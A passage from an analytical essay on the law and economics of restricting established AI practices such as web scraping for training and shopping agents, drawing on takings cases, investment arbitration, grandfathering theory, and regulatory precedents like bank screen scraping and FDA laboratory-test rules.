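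The law firm Jones Walker points out that the California statute also covers systems released before it passed, whose developers had no warning. The lack of warning alone helps xAI little, because Monsanto also had no warning of the 1978 rules when it submitted its earliest data. xAI's better argument is that it kept its datasets to itself, while Monsanto submitted its data to obtain a registration.

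Musser (2026) explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that only one court has struck down a whole statute for taking trade secrets. The Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to reveal their ingredients and gave them no way to claim payment. In *Monsanto*, by contrast, Congress had set up arbitration over what rivals should pay for some of the data, and the Supreme Court let the scheme stand. Musser therefore advises legislators not to promise secrecy and to include a procedure for compensation.

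### Feathers and beer

Monsanto's case concerned secrets, which lose their value when others learn them. An owner who is banned from selling something still has it, and the U.S. Supreme Court's *Andrus v. Allard* (1979) shows how much that matters. Dealers in Native American artefacts owned pieces decorated with the feathers of eagles and other birds. The dealers held the feathers lawfully because the birds had died before federal law protected them, but regulations forbade selling the pieces.

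The Court found no taking. The dealers could still keep their artefacts, move them, give them away, leave them to their heirs or charge people to see them. Brennan, who wrote this opinion too, called the loss of future profits "a slender reed" on which to rest a claim. He relied on rulings from the Prohibition era, when brewers and distillers had to bear the loss on stock they had made legally. An appeals court later followed the ruling in *United States v. Timothy P. Kornwolf*, a prosecution over eagle feathers.

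The dealers had asked for an exemption for old feathers. Brennan replied that nobody can reliably tell the age of a feather, so new ones could pass as old. An exemption for training data collected before a ban would have the same problem, because a developer could add this year's pages to a 2022 collection and few outsiders would notice.

### Uses that a zoning rule forbids

Local governments have long experience of banning what people already do. When a town rezones a street as residential, it usually lets an existing garage stay open. Exempting existing activities from a new rule in this way is called grandfathering. The garage normally may not expand, and it loses its exemption if it closes for too long, often a year. Planners expected exempt businesses to die out, but many prospered because the new rule kept competitors away.

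Some towns therefore set a deadline, called an amortisation period, which is meant to give the owner time to recover the investment so that the town owes nothing. In 1946 Los Angeles gave businesses in certain residential zones five years to leave. A plumbing supplier named Gage, who had been there since 1930, refused. A California appeals court upheld the deadline in 1954, noting that moving would cost about $5,000, less than 1 per cent of the business's revenue over those five years.

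Courts disagree about amortisation. In most states that have considered it, they ask whether the period is reasonable, given what the owner has invested, how long the property will last and how much harm the use does. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court rejected amortisation altogether in 1991, after a township gave an adult bookshop 90 days to close. It saw no reason why delaying a taking should make it lawful.

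That objection has some logic, but for AI models the length of the period could greatly affect the loss. A warehouse may last fifty years, while a newer model can make a leading one almost worthless in two. If a regulator gave companies two years to retire models trained on scraped medical details, much of the investment would have lost its value by the deadline anyway.

### Foreign investors

A foreign company may also have a claim under an investment treaty, in which two or more states promise to treat each other's investors fairly and not to expropriate their property without compensation. The company can take the state to an arbitration tribunal, whose rulings do not bind later tribunals.

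In *Methanex v. United States* (2005), a Canadian methanol producer claimed about $970 million after California banned a petrol additive made with methanol. The additive had leaked into drinking water. The tribunal held that a non-discriminatory rule made for a public purpose and with due process is not expropriation, "unless specific commitments had been given by the regulating government" to the investor. Methanex had received no such commitments. The tribunal added that the company had chosen to enter a market where regulators were known to keep chemicals under review and often restrict them.

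Philip Morris also lost its claim against Uruguay in 2016. Uruguay had required health warnings to cover 80 per cent of each cigarette packet and limited each brand to a single version, which led the company to withdraw seven of its twelve products. The tribunal said that general legislation does not create a legitimate expectation that the law will stay the same. It also held that a trade mark lets its owner stop others from using the mark, but gives no absolute right to use it regardless of regulation. One of the three arbitrators dissented on the single-version rule, which he thought arbitrary.

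Spain, however, had to pay some investors. In 2007 it offered solar plants a high fixed price for their electricity for 25 years, and under the decree, certain future revisions would not affect plants already registered. The scheme attracted far more plants than Spain had planned for. Spain cut the payments in 2010 and replaced the whole system from 2013.

Dozens of investors brought claims, and tribunals reading the same decree reached different results. In *Charanne* (2016), which concerned only the 2010 cuts, the majority held that neither a general decree nor a government brochure urging people to invest was a specific commitment. The dissenter thought a decree aimed at a limited group of investors could be one. In *Eiser* (2017), the tribunal accepted that Spain could change its rules, but not so drastically that an investment lost almost all its value. It awarded €128 million, but a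 review committee annulled the award in 2020 because of an arbitrator's undisclosed ties to an expert witness. In *Novenergia* (2018), the tribunal thought a state's general statements and conduct could create an expectation without any promise to the particular investor.

Even the tribunals that were generous to investors relied on something Spain had said or enacted to attract investment. None of these awards supports a claim by a company whose only evidence is that nobody objected. A minister's written promise to an AI developer that mining web pages will stay lawful for ten years, made to win a data centre, would be the kind of evidence that tribunals look for.

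Few AI companies could bring an investment treaty claim. American developers cannot bring one against their own government. They could bring one against Poland, which has an investment treaty with the United States, but not against France or Germany, which have no such treaty.

### A scraping ban, a deleted model and an excluded agent

Suppose Congress forbids developers to copy public web pages for training without the owners' consent, starting in January 2028. A takings claim by the developers would almost certainly fail. They would lose access to other people's pages, which they never owned, and in 1999 the Supreme Court said that a business's assets are property but the activity of doing business is not. The developers would also keep their existing models, which might even gain value because new competitors could not scrape.

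An order to delete a model is more serious. The model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are valuable trade secrets, and deletion would leave the company with none of the rights that the feather dealers kept. If the training was lawful when the company did it and Congress later changed the law, the economic factor would strongly favour the company. The company's expectations would be more contested, because no official had promised that such models would stay lawful, though the company could cite judges who had held training to be fair use. The government would cite the Virginia cedars, which the state destroyed although their owners had done nothing wrong.

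If the training was unlawful from the start, the company probably has no claim, because nobody is owed compensation for losing a right they never had. Agencies therefore have a reason to describe a new prohibition as an old one. In 2018 the US firearms bureau declared that bump stocks, attachments that make a rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun, had always been illegal machine guns. It gave owners 90 days to destroy them or hand them in, although it had earlier told manufacturers in a series of letters that such devices were legal. A federal appeals court rejected the owners' takings claims in 2021, reasoning that their title had always been subject to the statutory ban on machine guns. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that the bureau had misread that statute.

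The FTC could try the same approach and argue that a model trained on scraped medical details was always the product of an unfair practice. But the more firmly it argued this, the harder the company would press the defence that it had no fair notice of the rule.

A law that barred agents from shops that object to them would cost developers less than deletion. Perplexity has no property in Amazon's website or in its customers' accounts. Its victory in the Ninth Circuit gave it a defence under two statutes, and a legislature can withdraw that defence without paying compensation. The Assistant would still work on every site that allowed it. The law would not cancel any valuable rights Perplexity might have under contracts with particular shops, because those shops would not be objecting.

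### Would a right of entry for agents take property from site owners?

If Congress did the opposite and ordered large online shops to admit any agent that a customer has authorised, Amazon would rely on the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021). A California regulation let union organisers enter farms to talk to workers for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year. A strawberry grower and another company sued, and the Court held by six votes to three that the regulation was a taking. Chief Justice Roberts refused to apply the three factors, because a government that gives outsiders a right to invade someone's land must pay, however short the visits.

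The regulation was 46 years old, as Jensen notes in *U.S. Supreme Court Says Regulation Granting Unions Access to Private Farms*, but its age did not protect it. If a rule had required shops to admit agents for decades, its age would not defeat a similar claim.

The decision probably does not extend to websites. Roberts stressed that, without the regulation, the growers would have had a right under California law to exclude the organisers. A website owner's right is narrower. In 2003 California's Supreme Court held that a former Intel employee had not committed trespass by sending thousands of unwelcome emails to the company's staff, because the emails did not damage or impair its computers. If state law gives Amazon no general right to keep harmless requests off its servers, a federal rule admitting them takes less from the company. Amazon could reply that the US Supreme Court has protected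 movable goods too, including raisins that growers had to set aside for the government, and that each agent uses a little of Amazon's computing capacity.

Roberts also distinguished property that is open to the public. In 1980 the Court had allowed California to require a shopping centre with 25,000 visitors a day to admit people handing out leaflets, after weighing several factors rather than treating the requirement as an automatic taking. Amazon's product pages are much like that shopping centre. Its account pages are private, but the customer is invited to use them and has sent the agent. A law that made newspapers open their paywalled archives to training crawlers would be much more vulnerable to a takings claim, because the crawlers don't act for a subscriber.

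The wording of the law could decide whether a takings claim succeeds. A law saying "any authorised agent may enter" would resemble the farm regulation, while one saying "a shop may not refuse a customer because the customer uses an agent" would be closer to the rules that forbid hotels from turning guests away because of their race, which the Court upheld against a takings claim in 1964. Congress could also improve the law's chances by letting shops require agents to identify themselves and by limiting the number of requests agents send.

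Even if Amazon won, it might not receive much. Compensation normally reflects the market value of the property taken, not the business the owner loses as a result, so Amazon could struggle to recover the advertising revenue it earns when people browse for themselves. In 1982 the Court held that New York had taken a landlord's property by making her accept a cable television company's equipment on her roof, for which the state's cable commission had set a standard payment of one dollar.

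## Why restrictions become costlier as investment and use grow

A legislature may decide against a ban even if it would owe nobody compensation, because by the time it acts, people have built jobs and routines around the practice. Their reliance can protect the practice without a legal right or court ruling. How much protection it gives depends on how many people a ban would hurt and how strongly they would object.

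### Early ignorance, late expense

David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a new technology is easy to change, but nobody can yet tell what it will do to society. By the time its effects are clear, change has become "expensive, difficult and time-consuming", according to a passage quoted in the Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018). Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have altered how people designed and used cars, but it could not have predicted the air pollution. Decades later it could measure the pollution, but by then whole suburbs depended on driving.

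*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, attributes the difficulty of restricting an established technology to "constituencies that have accreted around the technology" and want it to continue. A late restriction therefore requires more people to adjust and meets more opposition.

Scraping fits Collingridge's account only partly. In 2019 hardly anyone could have predicted how chatbots trained on the open web would affect newspapers. But scraped pages contained people's names and addresses, so the conflict with privacy principles was visible from the start, and ignorance is a poor excuse for delay in addressing it.

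### When a ban stops paying

Suppose a service will do $100 million of harm to society, and a ban at any time would prevent all of it. Each user would have to move to an equally good substitute, at a cost of $5 in time and lost data. The ban is worth having only if the service has fewer than 20 million users, because moving 20 million users would cost $100 million.

If the service has 5 million users today and grows by 10 per cent a month, it will pass 20 million in about 14.5 months. A ban today would leave society $75 million better off. The same ban 15 months from now would leave society slightly worse off, even though the harm would be the same size. The company's past spending does not affect the calculation, because that money is gone with or without a ban.

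Now suppose that on the first day the regulator sees only a one-in-five chance that the service is harmful. A ban would cost $25 million and prevent an expected $20 million of harm, so the regulator sensibly waits. Proof of the harm arrives after 15 months, when the service has almost 21 million users and a ban would cost about $104 million. The ban never looked worthwhile, even though the service was harmful all along.

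Notice can change this result. If the regulator warns from the outset that it may stop the service, people can keep copies of their data and avoid long subscriptions. If this cuts the cost of switching to $2 per user, the limit rises to 50 million users, which the service reaches after about 24 months. A ban in month 15, when the proof arrives, then costs about $42 million and is still well worth imposing.

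The harm may also grow with use. Suppose each user adds $3 of harm to the fixed $100 million, perhaps by making it more likely that someone extracts a stranger's medical details. Without notice, each user then adds only $2 to the net cost of a ban, so a ban is worthwhile only up to a limit of 50 million users. With notice, each user costs $2 to move and does $3 of harm, so a ban is worthwhile at any size and becomes more valuable as the service grows. The limit exists only if moving a user costs more than the harm that user adds.

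A regulator therefore cannot conclude from the number of users alone that it is too late to restrict a practice. For training and agents, much of the harm probably grows with use. A chatbot that answers from a newspaper's reporting takes away more readers as more people consult it, and a shop faces more security risk as more customers send agents into their accounts. The harm from a copy of somebody's address in a training set depends less on use, although it also grows when more people can ask for the address.

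*On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering* (Shavell 2008) gives another reason why changing a rule may not be worth the cost, which is that a new rule brings only the benefits that past compliance has not already secured. Suppose AI companies filter 80 per cent of home addresses out of their training data to comply with an existing rule, and a new rule would require 95 per cent. The companies might have to replace the whole filter to remove another 15 per cent. Shavell concludes that rules should be more stable than they would otherwise be, and that grandfathering is sometimes desirable. But a company that copied everything while no rule applied has taken no earlier precautions, so it can cite only the cost of adjusting against a new rule.

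### Gains that later buyers have paid for

Tullock (1975) argued in *The Transitional Gains Trap* that government programmes meant to help an industry often seem to leave it no better off because the price of joining rises until it absorbs the benefit. The first members gain, but those who join later earn only a normal return, yet would suffer large losses if the programme ended.

Taxi licences are the usual illustration. Suppose a city limits the number of taxis, and each licence brings its owner an extra $10,000 a year. If investors expect a 5 per cent return, the licence will sell for $200,000. The first owner, who paid almost nothing, gains that sum by selling. The driver who buys the licence with savings or a loan earns a 5 per cent return, and loses the $200,000 if the city lifts the limit. Kay (2004), in *Nobody wins when there are too few taxis*, thought this was why New York could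 not deregulate. He argued that phasing the limit out might not help much either, since nobody wants to buy an asset that is certain to lose value.

The effects of such schemes can be reversed, though Kay called them irreversible. He praised a plan in Dublin to give new taxi licences to existing operators, who could sell them to newcomers. An Irish court had already struck that plan down in 2000, and the government had then lifted the limit on licences. Owners lost most of the resale value of their licences, and a hardship fund later paid some of them. New York City had not dared to undermine its own scheme, but Uber and its rivals did, and licences that had sold for about $1 million lost most of their value within a few years.

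Investors in AI companies can fall into Tullock's trap too. A share's price reflects expected profits, which are higher if the company does not have to pay for training data. Someone who bought into OpenAI at its $500 billion valuation in 2025 paid for that saving in advance and would lose money if a new rule ended it. An early investor who sold at that price would keep the gain.

The comparison with taxis is limited because a taxi licence is valuable when the city keeps competitors out, whereas anybody can scrape the web. Competition probably passes much of the saving from free scraping on to customers through cheaper chatbots, so customers would bear some of the cost of a rule that made companies pay.

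### Growing too big to ban

Political scientists use the term policy feedback for the way a policy creates its own supporters. Paul Pierson developed the idea in the 1990s by comparing how Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher tried to cut welfare spending. Reagan could not make deep cuts to Social Security, which had paid monthly pensions since 1940 and had tens of millions of recipients. Thatcher had more success with Britain's earnings-related state pension, which had begun only in 1978 and had few pensioners to defend it. People may plan around a practice that a government merely tolerates, just as they plan around a programme it has enacted.

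Companies can deliberately speed this up. Pollman and Barry's *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (2017) is about companies whose plans rely heavily on getting the law changed. Their main example is Uber, which often began operating before regulators had approved it. Uber wanted to become too popular for politicians to stop, and Pollman and Barry note that it cut fares in San Francisco and Los Angeles by 25 per cent and made up the difference to its drivers.

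In 2015 Bill de Blasio, the mayor of New York, proposed capping Uber's growth. Uber added a "de Blasio" option to its app that showed users a 25-minute wait for a car and directed them to a petition. City Hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days and dropped the proposal. When Virginia ordered Uber to stop operating, the company sent its customers the contact details of the official responsible, who spent the weekend answering them. The fantasy sports companies FanDuel and DraftKings tried something similar when New York's attorney general called their games illegal. DraftKings pointed to its half a million customers in the state.

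Companies can turn users against a restriction more easily when it affects AI agents than when it affects scraping. A customer notices at once when an agent cannot log in to a shop, and a company with millions of agent accounts can tell its customers whom to blame. A restriction on training data would affect only later models, and few users would connect a slightly worse answer with a law passed the previous year. Restricting agents will probably become politically difficult much sooner after their launch than restricting scraping did.

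Mobilising users can be good for lawmaking. As Pollman and Barry explain, established firms often win rules that protect them from competition, because each customer loses too little to resist. Fewer than 5 per cent of American workers needed an occupational licence in 1950, and more than 30 per cent did when Pollman and Barry wrote. A company with an app can organise customers who would not otherwise organise. *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024) also finds that such companies' conduct creates opportunities for "democratic feedback and dynamism".

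However, legislators hear mainly from the people the company chooses to contact. Uber did not ask its users to write in on behalf of drivers who had put their savings into taxi licences. With scraping, each person whose posts and pictures companies have copied loses a little, and no company has a reason to organise these people.

### Public enough to copy, private enough to hide

Companies can also take advantage of overlapping laws. Copyright law and privacy law both apply to a web page that contains somebody's writing and personal details. Solow-Niederman (2026), in *AI and Doctrinal Collapse*, argues that AI companies exploit the blurred line between them. In copyright suits, OpenAI defends its training by arguing that the material was publicly available, but when opponents ask to see one of its datasets, it calls the dataset proprietary.

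The two positions are technically compatible, since a company can make a secret selection from public pages. But together they leave a person unable to stop the copying or find out whether it happened.

In the United States, copyright law costs AI companies much more than privacy law does. Judges dismissed two early lawsuits that accused OpenAI and Google of violating privacy by scraping, but let the plaintiffs try again. The OpenAI plaintiffs gave up, and the Google plaintiffs returned with a single claim, for copyright infringement. When The New York Times sued Perplexity over scraping in December 2025, its complaint did not contain the word "privacy".

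Solow-Niederman describes two tactics that reduce copyright risk while adding little risk under privacy law. One is to "buy" data from another business. OpenAI and Google both license posts from Reddit, including posts by people who have written about infertility or chronic illness and who have no part in the negotiations. The other is to "ask" users through a privacy policy or terms of service. A 2025 study of six American chatbot developers found that all six trained on users' chats by default. Meta can get a lot of data this way from its three billion users, while Nvidia, which mainly sells chips to other businesses, cannot.

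These tactics change whom a restriction would hurt. If Congress banned scraping, the largest companies could keep buying data and asking users for it, but few newcomers have the money or the users to do the same. Large AI companies might therefore stop opposing a ban just when it would harm competition most.

Users can make these tactics harder to sustain when they organise. Adobe promised in 2024 to limit AI training on its customers' work after they protested about new terms, and the music site SoundCloud changed its terms in 2025 after similar protests. Both groups were artists with a clear grievance against a company that needed them. People whose forum posts end up in a training set rarely have either advantage.

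### Who should carry the risk of a ban?

This does not settle whether the law should protect those who would lose from a ban. Kaplow (1986) argued in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* that the risk of a change in the law is much like any other business risk, and that markets generally handle it better than governments.

Suppose a company can spend $60 million on a model that will bring in $100 million if regulators allow it and nothing if they ban it. The odds are even, and regulators will ban the model only if it does more harm than good. On average the company would receive $50 million for its $60 million, so it should not invest. If the government promises to refund the $60 million after a ban, investing becomes profitable on average, as the profits and losses below show.

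| $ million | Model allowed | Model banned | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company, no refund | +40 | −60 | −10 |
| Company, with refund | +40 | 0 | +20 |
| Taxpayers, with refund | 0 | −60 | −30 |

With the refund, the company invests and expects to make $20 million, while taxpayers expect to lose $30 million. Society is $10 million worse off on average, the same expected loss that would have kept the company from investing without a refund. The promise of a refund also makes the odds of approval almost irrelevant to the company's decision, because it would expect to gain $2 million even if there were only a 1 in 20 chance that regulators would allow the model.

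Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, compares such refunds with disaster relief. If the government rebuilds every flooded house, people will build too many houses beside rivers. Owners can buy insurance, and a large company with many shareholders hardly needs it because each shareholder bears only a small part of the loss. The investors whose "settled expectations" Andreessen Horowitz defended are well placed to spread this risk. Grandfathering also weakens the incentive to be careful, and Kaplow considers it worse than a refund in one respect, because the harmful product stays in use.

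He also rejects reliance as an independent reason for protection. People expect compensation for changes in the law only if governments usually provide it, so their expectations cannot determine what governments should do. This is a serious problem for arguments from toleration, since a company expects scraping to stay legal largely because nobody has stopped it.

The argument depends on the ban being justified. If regulators often ban useful products by mistake, the fear of a ban will discourage investments that ought to go ahead. Even when a ban is mistaken, Kaplow says, it is better not to build specialised equipment that it will soon make useless.

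He even thinks it can be efficient to make a producer pay for harm done before a ban, if the product was harmful from the beginning. On that view, a developer should pay for harm its chatbot did by disclosing medical details before any regulator objected. American courts would often find this hard to reconcile with the requirement of fair notice.

In a 1967 article on the constitutional right to compensation, the law professor Frank Michelman gave a reason for paying it. When a government imposes a loss and refuses to pay, the losers resent it, and others who fear similar treatment may invest or work less. Michelman called these effects demoralisation costs and compared them with settlement costs, the time and money needed to work out who should receive what.

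Suppose a new rule would bring a net benefit of $50 million, refusing to compensate the losers would cause $30 million of demoralisation, and handling their claims would cost $10 million. The government should adopt the rule and compensate them. If the demoralisation came to only $5 million, it should adopt the rule without compensating them. If each cost were above $50 million, it should drop the rule.

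Under the test, some losses matter more than others. If a law aimed at AI companies also outlawed a web archive that had collected pages for 25 years, librarians elsewhere might abandon similar projects. A venture fund's losing bet on how judges would read copyright law would cause much less dismay. Toleration can demoralise people too. Authors may write less if they see copying become lawful because companies did so much of it, and a start-up that waited for permission may decide it was foolish to wait. Kaplow accepts that resentment at going uncompensated counts as a harm, but says its importance depends on how strongly people feel it.

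### Wide use as evidence of value

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, would question whether the delay was a mistake. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) he argued that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that officials should intervene only if they can make a strong case that a technology will cause serious harm. On this view, toleration lets a society find out what a technology is good for, and when millions of people rely on a service, that is evidence of its value that no regulator could have collected beforehand.

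The $5 that each user would lose in the first model is a real loss, and a regulator that ignored it would ban too much. But popularity measures what a service is worth to its users, and is almost no guide to how it affects the newspaper whose articles it uses. It can be misleading even about the value to users when investors pay part of the price. A passenger who takes a $20 ride for $15 has shown only that the ride is worth at least $15 to them. If a company trains on chats by default, the number of people whose chats it uses doesn't show that they approve.

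Thierer's argument is also strongest when the company did not plan on the delay. Pollman and Barry recount what Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, said in 2013 about a lawyer's advice on bitcoin. Regulators would fight over who was in charge, and the venture capitalist's job was to "sneak through the fight". This does not prove what the firm thought about training data ten years later. But an investor who counts on regulators being slow has already taken the risk of later restrictions into account, and has little claim to be rescued from it.

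Michelman's and Kaplow's arguments both give little support to a well-financed AI company that could see a restriction coming and spread the loss. A better claim belongs to those who took no gamble and cannot spread the loss, such as a small archive or a blind customer who has come to rely on an agent for shopping. The archive may need an exemption more than money, and the customer may benefit more from enough warning to find another way to shop before the agent stops working.

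## Earlier practices that were regulated late

Regulators of banks, medicines and taxis have tried to restrict practices that people already depended on. Four of these disputes lasted long enough to show how much power the regulator still had at the end. Bank screen scraping, in which an app logs in to an account with the customer's password, went differently in Europe and the United States, so it has two rows in the table.

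| Practice | How long before the restriction | Who relied on it | What the regulator tried | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank screen scraping, EU | From about 2005 to 2019 | Payment and budgeting firms and their customers | To end it in favour of purpose-built interfaces | A right of access, with the old route as a fallback |
| Bank screen scraping, US | Since 1999 | At least 100 million customers | To require free access through new interfaces | Scraping, paid contracts and a suspended rule |
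| Laboratory-developed tests, US | 1976 to 2024 | Almost 1,200 laboratories and their patients | To phase in device regulation over four years | No power over the tests as devices |
| Compounded weight-loss drugs, US | 2022 to 2025 | About a million patients | To end copying on published dates | Versions altered for individual patients |
| Uber in London | 2012 to 2017 | 3.5 million passengers and 40,000 drivers | To refuse a new licence, twice | Short licences with conditions |

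### Logging in with the customer's password

Screen scraping in banking works much like an AI shopping agent. A customer gives a budgeting app her online banking password, and the app logs in as her and copies her balances and transactions. The app looks like the customer to the bank and can see everything she can, including accounts it doesn't need. The American company Yodlee began offering this service in 1999. In Germany, Sofort has used a similar method since 2005 to let shoppers pay from their bank accounts.

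Many banks objected to customers entering their passwords on other companies' sites, but regulators knew about the practice and mostly tolerated it. German banks forbade it in their terms, but in 2016 the national competition authority held that those terms illegally restricted competition.

In 2015 the EU's second Payment Services Directive gave authorised firms a right to access a customer's account with the customer's consent. It left the technical standards to the European Banking Authority, which coordinates national bank supervisors. In February 2017 the Authority sent the European Commission a draft that would have ended screen scraping. Under the draft, banks could build a dedicated interface for other companies' software or adapt their customer website to recognise those companies. Either way, a firm could no longer pose as the customer or see more data than it needed.

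Financial technology firms feared that banks would deliberately build bad interfaces, since the firms using them were competitors. Valdis Dombrovskis, the commissioner responsible, said he would ask the Authority to look at the draft again, according to Mondaq's *EBA Told to Rethink on Screen Scraping Ban Under PSD2*. In May the Commission proposed that firms could go back to the customer website whenever a bank's interface was down for more than 30 seconds.

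The European Banking Authority's *EBA Opinion on EC Proposed Amendments to RTS on SCA and CSC* (2017) opposed this fallback in June and mentioned "continued lobbying from various market participants". The Authority accepted that banks might have little incentive to serve their competitors well, but thought a fallback would make banks maintain an extra version of their website, slow the development of good interfaces, and leave customers unclear about what they were agreeing to. Finextra's *European Fintech Alliance hits back at EBA over screen-scraping* carried a reply from an alliance of 72 fintech companies, newer banks and trade associations.

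The European Commission adopted a compromise on 27 November 2017. Under Article 33 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), a firm may presume that a bank's interface is down if five requests in a row get no reply within 30 seconds. The firm may then use the customer website until the interface recovers, but it must identify itself to the bank, take only the data it needs for the service, keep logs and justify using the website if a regulator asks.

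National regulators must exempt a bank from providing this fallback if its interface meets the regulation's standards and has passed testing to the firms' satisfaction, firms have widely used it for three months, and the bank has fixed problems promptly. They must revoke the exemption if the bank falls short on performance or repairs for more than two consecutive weeks, and the bank then has at most two months to set up the fallback.

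The regulation applied from 14 September 2019. Belgium's central bank had exempted the bank Crelan four days earlier, and Crelan's *Dedicated interface* page tells firms to use only that interface.

The European Banking Authority (2018) welcomed the exemptions but complained that it had not been consulted on significant changes in the final text. In June 2023 the Commission itself proposed that banks should no longer have to maintain a permanent fallback.

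The fintech firms had no prescriptive right, and no court had ruled that they could go on scraping. They succeeded because a badly built interface could have shut down their working products overnight. Legislators addressed that risk but changed the practice, so that even under the fallback a firm may no longer disguise itself as the customer. Amazon objected to a similar disguise in Perplexity's Comet browser.

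### Who pays for access in the United States

Congress gave Americans a right to their own financial data in section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 and left the details to a new agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The CFPB took 14 years to issue its main rule. Apps kept scraping in the meantime, and the CFPB estimated that at least 100 million people had given an outside company access to their accounts.

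The CFPB's October 2024 rule required banks to provide an interface that did not depend on customers' passwords. Banks also had to supply the data free of charge to customers and to companies that customers had authorised (Moran and Feighery, 2025, *CFPB Seeks Comments and Data on Revised Open Banking Rule*). The CFPB did not forbid scraping outright, but banks could no longer meet their duty to share data by letting apps scrape it.

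Banks sued the day the CFPB adopted the rule, according to Payments Dive. Under the Trump administration, the CFPB called its own rule "unlawful" and asked the court to set it aside. In July 2025 JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, told the companies that connect apps to accounts that it would start charging them. Fintech and cryptocurrency companies protested, and before the end of the month the CFPB had dropped its request and decided to rewrite the rule.

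The CFPB asked for comments on fees, security, privacy and who may act as a customer's representative in its *Personal Financial Data Rights Reconsideration* (2025). The first banks were due to comply on 30 June 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *On Reconsideration*, but in October 2025 a federal judge in Kentucky barred the CFPB from enforcing the rule while it reconsidered. The CFPB had planned to bring in the replacement quickly as an interim rule, but CU Times' *CFPB Shifts to Full Rulemaking for Section 1033 Rewrite* (2026) reports that the agency dropped this plan in January after credit unions warned of confusion.

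In August 2026 the CFPB sent its proposal to the White House for review, usually one of the last steps before publication (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review*, 2026). The text was not yet public. In June the law firm Ballard Spahr had reported that the CFPB was considering letting banks charge for requests after a certain number of free ones (PYMNTS, *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center*). Experts predicted that either the banks or the fintech companies would sue, depending on the fees (Berry, *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle*, 2026).

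The size of the fee matters as much as the right of access. Suppose a free budgeting app has a million users, each with one linked account, and refreshes every account four times a day, making about 120 million requests in a 30-day month. If the bank answers 30 requests per account for free and charges one cent for each of the rest, the app owes $900,000 a month, or 90 cents a user. An app that earns 50 cents a month from each user would have to refresh less often or close, despite its right of access. At a tenth of a cent per request, it would owe 9 cents a user and could keep operating.

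The delay has also given banks time to establish their own practice of charging for access to customer data. By November 2025 JPMorgan had signed paid agreements with the companies behind more than 95 per cent of the requests for its customers' data. If the CFPB brings back free access in 2027 or later, banks will be able to say that they planned around those contracts. A regulator's delay can therefore help whichever side moves first, and in this case the app companies lost some of the advantage they had gained over the previous 25 years.

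The CFPB's decision on who counts as a consumer's representative will directly affect AI agents. Major banks are moving to keep agents out of customers' accounts, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*. The Dodd-Frank Act defines a consumer to include "an agent, trustee, or representative" acting for an individual, but Congress presumably had people and companies in mind when it passed the Act in 2010. If the CFPB decides that a representative must owe the customer duties of loyalty, as a trustee does, most AI companies could not demand access under the Act. If it accepts anyone the customer has authorised, a bank that refuses an agent might have to justify the refusal to the regulator, which Amazon does not have to do when it blocks one.

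### Tests that a laboratory makes for itself

A laboratory-developed test is one that a single laboratory designs, makes and uses, for instance to detect a rare genetic disorder for which nobody sells a kit. Congress set up a full system for regulating medical devices in 1976, but the FDA generally did not apply it to these tests. In *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests* (2024), the agency wrote that its enforcement discretion had "developed as a matter of practice" and did not cite a specific decision to adopt it.

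The policy stayed the same, but by the 2020s laboratories were using the tests on many more patients and relying on complex software, and doctors were basing critical treatment decisions on the results. The FDA had claimed authority over the tests in a 1992 draft document. In 2014 it proposed to start enforcing its rules, but it shelved that plan in January 2017. A bill that would have created a new system for regulating the tests failed in Congress in 2022.

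On 6 May 2024 the FDA issued a rule that amended a definition to count diagnostic products as devices "including when the manufacturer of these products is a laboratory". It planned to phase out its leniency over four years. It estimated that the change would affect almost 1,200 laboratories and nearly 80,000 existing tests.

The FDA made large concessions to people who had relied on its restraint. Tests already on the market would not need its approval unless laboratories changed them significantly. Bass, Berry & Sims' *FDA Finalizes LDT Rule but Grandfathers Many Existing LDTs* points out that most laboratories would still have had to meet some requirements, such as registering and labelling their tests. The FDA also planned to enforce the rule less strictly for tests that served unmet needs, and named "patient access and reliance" among its reasons. It had therefore weighed reliance, which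 the Supreme Court found the government had failed to do when it tried to end DACA. The drawback was that a 2023 test of doubtful accuracy could stay on sale without review, while a better test from 2025 had to go through it.

Despite these concessions, Judge Sean Jordan of the federal district court for eastern Texas struck down the rule on 31 March 2025 in *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. FDA*. He relied mainly on the wording of the statute, which lists instruments, machines and similar "articles". He took these to be physical products, but he considered a laboratory to be performing a service when it examines a sample and reports the result. He also reasoned that Congress had given laboratories their own regulatory system, under a 1967 statute that it greatly expanded in 1988, and had put another agency in charge of it.

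The FDA's past inaction was a secondary reason for the decision. Judge Jordan wrote that the agency's claim of authority defied "common sense, and longstanding industry practice", as well as ordinary principles for reading statutes. On his reading the FDA had never had the power, so a rule issued in 1980 would have been just as unlawful. A holding that it had once had the power and lost it through disuse would have been hard to reconcile with *Morton Salt*.

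Even so, waiting probably hurt the FDA. Seven weeks after it published its rule, the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright* ended judicial deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. If the FDA had regulated these tests in the 1990s, it could have defended its reading under the older, more generous standard, and might later have had decades of consistent practice to point to. Its restraint also meant that it was in effect not regulating these tests when Congress strengthened laboratory regulation in 1988.

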